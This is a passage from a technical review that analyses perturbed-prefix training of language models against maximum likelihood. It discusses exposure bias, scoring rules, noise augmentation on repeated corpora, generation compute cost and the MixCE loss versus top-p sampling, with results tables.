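Exposure bias may have done little harm in any of these experiments. He and colleagues found that using a model's own prefixes lowered its quality by 0 to 3 percent at lengths of up to 100 tokens. Perturbation raised OPT-125M's MAUVE score on WebText by 27 percent in continuations of 80 tokens. MAUVE is not on the same scale as the measures He and colleagues used, and a model may drift more when the prompt is unlike its fine-tuning text, as Wang and Sennrich found in translation. Still, correcting such a small loss seems unlikely to produce such a large gain, so most of the gain probably has another source, such as better predictions after the human-written prompt.

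Neither paper ran the tests that could settle this. Both score each continuation as a whole instead of by position, and neither replaces the model's own prefixes with human ones.

The experiments also cover a narrow range of training. Cen and colleagues present perturbation as a way to pretrain language models, but on real text they fine-tuned models already pretrained on clean prefixes, the largest with 1.3 billion parameters. Ren and colleagues tested their objective on models of up to 13 billion parameters, but at that size they measured accuracy on tasks such as classifying the sentiment of a review, not the quality of generated text. Perturbation might help larger models less, because they make fewer next-token errors and have seen far more varied prefixes, including clumsy and misspelled ones. Or the benefit could grow with text length and appear only in texts of a thousand tokens or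 more, which neither paper generated.

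## What perturbation costs against maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood training recovers the true distribution of human text exactly if the model can represent that distribution, the corpus is unlimited and the optimizer works perfectly. Training on perturbed prefixes loses this guarantee, and perturbing during generation also takes extra computation.

### The lost guarantee

The guarantee holds because log loss corresponds to a strictly proper scoring rule. A scoring rule gives the prediction $Q$ a score $S(Q,x)$ when the next token is $x$, and it is strictly proper if the expected score is highest only when $Q$ equals the true distribution $P$. For log loss, $S(Q,x)=\log Q(x)$, and the expected score falls short of the best by $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$, which is zero only at $Q=P$. If a word has a true probability of 0.7, a model that predicts 0.7 has an average loss of 0.611 nats, and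 one that predicts 0.8 has 0.639.

Cen and colleagues point out that any strictly proper scoring rule recovers the true distribution, and then apply such rules to predictions made after an altered prefix. The best prediction under these rules is then an average of the distributions that follow each original prefix that could have produced the altered one. More data does not bring this average closer to the distribution after a clean prefix.

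Shin and Kim measured how much random token replacement raises the loss on artificial text in which each token depends only on the one before. They knew the text's entropy rate, which is the lowest loss any model can reach. They trained on 140 million tokens, so that the text hardly repeated, and replaced 15 percent of the input tokens. On the most predictable source, whose entropy rate is 1.646, replacement raised the loss on clean text from 1.686 to 1.727. On two less predictable sources, it raised the loss from 5.085 to 5.139 and from 6.878 to 6.901. Perplexity rose by 2 to 6 percent. Cen and colleagues alter only a sixth as many tokens, so replacement should raise their loss less.

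### Perplexity after fine-tuning

The perplexities Cen, Gu and colleagues measured after fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles rose by more than that. Lower perplexity is better, and one column again covers the two identical Wikipedia test sets.

| Model and training | WikiText | WebText | WritingPrompts | CodeParrot | GermanQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, ordinary | 145 | 226 | 164 | 602 | 604 |
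| OPT, inserted or replaced words | 159 | 251 | 179 | 751 | 602 |
| OPT, NEFTune | 150 | 204 | 160 | 464 | 491 |
| OPT, learned | 129 | 104 | 121 | 289 | 235 |
| Qwen3, ordinary | 97 | 156 | 120 | 40 | 174 |
| Qwen3, inserted or replaced words | 113 | 191 | 148 | 43 | 206 |
| Qwen3, NEFTune | 95 | 129 | 113 | 27 | 127 |
| Qwen3, learned | 73 | 99 | 93 | 22 | 117 |
| GPT-Neo, ordinary | 78 | 110 | 101 | 55 | 189 |
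| GPT-Neo, inserted or replaced words | 87 | 131 | 123 | 68 | 196 |
| GPT-Neo, NEFTune | 77 | 68 | 102 | 26 | 131 |
| GPT-Neo, learned | 76 | 66 | 97 | 28 | 127 |

The discrete method raised perplexity in 17 of 18 comparisons, or 14 of 15 if the two Wikipedia sets count as one. The exception was OPT on German text, where perplexity was almost unchanged. On Wikipedia text the increases were 10 percent for OPT, 16 percent for Qwen3 and 12 percent for GPT-Neo.

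These increases are surprisingly large for an intensity of 0.0125, which alters one word in 80. A model that learned to write a stray synonym 1.25 percent of the time would lose about 0.013 nats per token, but the measured increases are 0.09 to 0.15 nats, seven to twelve times as much. The researchers may have overstated perplexity by scoring each token after a single altered prefix instead of averaging its probability over many, which would explain part of the excess.

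The learned perturbations lowered perplexity on every test set. On Wikipedia text, however, the same models' MAUVE scores fell, so they predicted articles better but wrote text that resembled them less. The light fine-tuning probably explains the lower MAUVE scores, and it would also explain the lower perplexity, because ordinary fine-tuning on only 600 articles may have caused overfitting and raised the loss on new articles.

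If so, Qwen3's perplexity of 97 is not a fair measure of what maximum likelihood can achieve. A developer who stopped training when the held-out loss was lowest would never end up with a model worse than the pretrained one.

### When the model reads the same text many times

Noise can lower the loss on clean text when the corpus is small and the model trains on it repeatedly. Ordinary training eventually overfits under these conditions, and the held-out loss rises. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 150-million-parameter model on 75 million tokens of web text, about a fortieth of the amount usually recommended for that size. They drew new noise at every step, left the prediction targets clean and tested on clean text.

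| Noise in the input | Lowest held-out loss | Passes through the corpus at that point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| 15% of tokens masked | 3.910 | 28 |
| 30% masked | 3.923 | 40 |
| 5% replaced at random | 3.912 | 20 |
| 15% replaced at random | 3.841 | 28 |
| 30% replaced at random | 3.865 | 44 |

Replacing 15 percent of the tokens lowered perplexity from about 55 to 47 but took nearly twice as many passes. Average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests rose from 41.0 to 42.5 percent, but Chen and colleagues warn that such scores are noisy for a model this small.

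They argue that replacement works better than masking because it is harder, since the model has to work out from the context that a plausible token is wrong. But they drew the replacements uniformly from the vocabulary, so most were not plausible. Smoothing is a better explanation, because random replacement smooths the model's predictions on clean text and masking does not.

The best replacement rate depends on which other training methods are used. Chen and colleagues also tried predicting some texts from right to left and sometimes predicting a token a few places ahead instead of the next one. With both methods added, replacing 5 percent of tokens gave a loss of 3.805, the lowest of all, compared with 3.879 for 15 percent.

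Masking may work better as an addition to ordinary training than as a substitute for it. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept the ordinary loss and added a second one for predicting the next token from a randomly masked input. They estimate that the gain was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique training data, or about 22 million extra tokens for a corpus of 75 million.

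### Where the benefit comes from

Chen and colleagues' results don't show why the loss falls. To separate the possible reasons, Shin and Kim split the final loss on their artificial sources into the entropy rate and three kinds of excess, by comparing networks trained on abundant data with networks trained on the small, repeated corpus. Each table cell gives the excess without replacement and then with 15 percent replacement.

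| Source | Excess with abundant data | Further excess at the lowest loss on the small corpus | Rise after the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most predictable | 0.040 → 0.081 | 0.102 → 0.177 | 2.29 → 2.41 |
| Less predictable | 0.066 → 0.120 | 0.212 → 0.157 | 4.78 → 2.02 |
| Nearly random | 0.072 → 0.095 | 0.057 → 0.033 | 5.39 → 2.05 |

Replacement cut the late rise by about 60 percent on the two less predictable sources, but left their lowest loss unchanged. On the most predictable source it made both worse. Replacement pulls predictions towards the average, which does a lot of damage and brings little benefit when the previous token nearly determines the next one.

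Shin and Kim call the late rise the memorization term, but replacement did not stop the networks from memorizing. They gave each network at least 1,024 tokens of its training text and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 exactly. On the less predictable source, replacement raised the share of exact matches from 55 to 79 percent. The networks trained with replacement still made better predictions on new text. Perhaps noisy inputs make a network use many tokens instead of one or two to find its place in a memorized text, which would make its recall more reliable.

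They then trained networks with 336 million parameters on ten real corpora, most of them 7.4 million tokens long, for about 22 passes. At the end of training, replacement had lowered the loss on nine of the ten, by 0.93 nats on Korean web text and 1.14 on Japanese, though the gains on the two collections of database queries were within the noise. The loss rose only on census records, the most repetitive corpus.

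Few developers would train so far past the lowest loss, and at the lowest loss the gains were much smaller. The loss fell from 4.91 to 4.85 on Korean text and from 4.70 to 4.61 on Japanese, and it rose from 1.86 to 1.92 on program code. To imitate sensible practice, Shin and Kim also planned the learning rate for a fixed number of passes:

| Passes | Change in lowest loss, Korean | Change in lowest loss, Japanese |
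|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| 4 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| 5 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| 6 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| 8 | −0.17 | −0.10 |

Replacement hurts a model trained for two passes over its corpus and helps one trained for six or more. With the best number of passes for each method, replacement lowered the loss by 0.16 nats on Korean text and 0.08 on Japanese, or about 15 and 8 percent in perplexity. It may help larger models less. On Korean text, it removed 53 percent of the late rise for a model with 134 million parameters but only 35 percent for one with 336 million, and Shin and Kim do not claim that the benefit persists at much larger sizes.

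Stopping training too early can hide the benefit of perturbation. Shin and Kim simulated a rule that ends training the first time the held-out loss fails to improve. It missed the lowest loss in 79 of 174 runs, by up to 0.65 nats. Replacement runs accounted for 58 of the 79 because their loss fell more slowly. Waiting for five evaluations without improvement prevented nearly all of these misses.

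The discrete method of Cen, Gu and colleagues raised perplexity on WikiText-2, even though the dataset is small enough for noise to help. Two differences in procedure probably explain this. Cen, Gu and colleagues trained on a fixed altered copy of the text, which a network can memorize as easily as a clean one, whereas Chen and colleagues and Shin and Kim made new alterations each time the model read the text. Altering whole texts also turns the inserted and replaced words into prediction targets, while the studies of repeated data kept every target clean.

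### The cost of a fresh prefix at every step

Cen and colleagues claim that their models are as efficient to train and use as the base models, with at most a few minutes of extra computation against several hours of training. That is plausible for the time it takes to insert synonyms into a corpus. But their training corpus contains both a clean and an altered copy of every text, so each pass takes twice as long as a pass through the original.

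The claim is harder to defend for generation, because a fresh altered copy at every step makes most of the model's stored computations useless, and the waste grows with the length of the text. Suppose the prompt has $p$ tokens and the model writes $n$. With stored computations it processes $p+n-1$ tokens, and without them it processes

$$np+\frac{n(n-1)}{2}.$$

| Prompt | Output | Tokens processed, ordinary | Tokens processed, fresh copy each step | Ratio |
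|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 99 | 4,760 | 48 |
| 200 | 500 | 699 | 224,750 | 322 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,999 | 1,499,500 | 750 |

The extra time may have been hard to notice in the experiments by Cen and colleagues, because a graphics card can process a hundred tokens in parallel almost as fast as one. It would be very noticeable at the sequence lengths people use in practice.

The model could still reuse its computations up to the first insertion, but this saves little in a long text. At an intensity of 0.025, a prefix of 1,000 tokens contains about 25 inserted synonyms, and the first comes after about 38 tokens on average, so the model would have to recompute the remaining 96 percent. The learned method allows no reuse because it draws a new shift for the embeddings of the whole prefix at every step.

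Perturbing each part of the text once, as the model writes it, and keeping the result would take less computation. The stored computations would stay valid, and the extra work would be about one token in 40. But an unlucky insertion would affect every later prediction instead of one, so this would be a different model from the one Cen and colleagues tested.

Training with learned perturbations also takes much more compute if the program follows the published algorithm literally. The algorithm draws five shifts for each position in a text, and each shift needs two forward passes because of the debiasing term. A 64-token text would take 640 forward passes instead of one. Using the same five shifts at every position would reduce this to ten.

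### Changing the loss instead

Other researchers have kept clean prefixes and changed the loss, which adds nothing to the cost of generation. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MIXCE*, share Huszár's objection that log loss hardly penalizes a model for giving probability to text that no human would write. Their objective adds a term that does, with a mixing ratio $\eta$ between 0 and 1:

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[\log Q(x)\big]+(1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[\log P(x)\big].$$

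Training raises this sum. As with the reverse KL divergence, nobody knows the probability $P(x)$ in the second term. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace $\log P(x)$ with $P(x)$. The average of $P(x)$ over model texts is $\sum_x Q(x)P(x)$, which is also the average of $Q(x)$ over human texts, and a program can estimate that from a corpus. The probability of a whole text is too small to work with, so they use the probability of each token instead. The final method is ordinary training in which the gradient for each token has the weight

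$$\eta+(1-\eta)\,Q(x_t\mid x_{<t}).$$

With $\eta=0.1$, a token with model probability 0.4 has a weight of 0.46, and one with probability 0.001 has a weight of 0.101. The model therefore learns mostly from tokens it already gives high probability. Although the original objective averages over the model's own texts, every prefix in the final method is human-written, so MixCE cannot directly train a model to recover from its own mistakes.

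MixCE also gives up the guarantee of maximum likelihood, but it sharpens predictions, whereas random replacement flattens them. Suppose that one word follows a prefix with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3. With $\eta=0.5$, the weighted loss is lowest when the model predicts 0.77 and 0.23.

Zhang and colleagues note that the total variation objective in the comparison by Cen and colleagues equals the ordinary loss at one end of its range of settings and their own approximate reverse loss at the other. The earth mover penalty also favors sharp predictions, since its average is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the single word closest in meaning to the possible next words. The Brier score, by contrast, is strictly proper, so it recovers the true distribution in the ideal case. But because it measures squared error, it barely penalizes errors on rare words. Giving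 a word a probability of 0.000001 instead of 0.001 hardly changes the score.

Cen and colleagues also combined perturbation with some of these losses. Without perturbation, GPT-2's MAUVE score on WikiText-2 was 0.74 with the ordinary loss, 0.82 with the earth mover objective and 0.71 with the Brier score. With perturbation in training and generation, the scores were almost the same, at 0.89, 0.89 and 0.90.

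Cen and colleagues' comparison of perturbation with MixCE is less fair. They tuned the intensity of their own method but set MixCE's mixing ratio to 0.5 for every model and dataset. Zhang and colleagues chose the ratio from eight values by MAUVE score on separate texts and found that the best value varied between settings.

### Truncated sampling as a substitute

Top-p (nucleus) sampling sharpens a model's predictions without retraining. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models of three sizes on three kinds of text, had them continue 50-token prompts, and compared unbiased sampling with top-p sampling at a cutoff tuned on separate texts. Each cell gives the result for ordinary training first, then for MixCE.

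| Text and model size | Perplexity | MAUVE, unbiased sampling | MAUVE, tuned top-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, small | 27.0 / 35.0 | 0.67 / 0.93 | 0.93 / 0.95 |
| Wikipedia, large | 18.2 / 23.4 | 0.75 / 0.95 | 0.96 / 0.97 |
| Web pages, small | 21.5 / 21.7 | 0.90 / 0.92 | 0.94 / 0.93 |
| Web pages, large | 14.1 / 14.7 | 0.81 / 0.94 | 0.87 / 0.94 |
| Stories, small | 28.5 / 28.8 | 0.85 / 0.89 | 0.90 / 0.90 |
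| Stories, large | 22.0 / 21.0 | 0.87 / 0.94 | 0.89 / 0.94 |

Under unbiased sampling, MixCE had a higher MAUVE score than maximum likelihood for all nine combinations of model size and text, despite a perplexity up to 30 percent higher. With top-p sampling at a tuned cutoff, its average advantage shrank from 0.11 to 0.01, and it kept a clear lead only for the large model on web pages and stories. The best cutoff for maximum-likelihood models was between 0.85 and 0.99, and at most 0.87 on Wikipedia text. For MixCE models it was always 0.99, because they had already learned to avoid most of the words that top-p sampling removes.

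Human raters compared the large models only under unbiased sampling, not with tuned cutoffs. On Wikipedia text they preferred MixCE in 135 of 315 judgments and ordinary training in 85, with the rest tied. They also preferred MixCE on web pages, but were about evenly split on stories.

On artificial text with a known distribution, the weighted loss, MixCE, was hardly better than maximum likelihood. With a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens and randomly chosen probabilities, the average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the true distribution was 0.292 for MixCE and 0.293 for maximum likelihood. The large MAUVE gains on real text therefore probably come from sharper sampling rather than a more accurate model of the language.

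In 2026, Cen and colleagues fine-tuned models on WikiText-2 with MixCE and got mixed results even when sampling without truncation. MixCE beat the ordinary loss for GPT-2, with a MAUVE score of 0.77 against 0.74, but did worse for OPT and GPT-Neo. The study's fixed mixing ratio may be the reason.

Neither perturbation paper compared its method with a tuned truncation cutoff. Truncation raised the small GPT-2's MAUVE score on Wikipedia text by 0.26, more than any gain from inserted synonyms in the main comparison by Cen and colleagues, though the experiments differ in prompts, lengths and training data. Truncation doesn't change the model's perplexity and keeps the stored computations usable, but it prevents the model from writing some of the rare words that people use. A fair test would tune the cutoff for both the ordinary model and the perturbed one. It would also tune the temperature,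 since perturbation may work by spreading out overconfident predictions.
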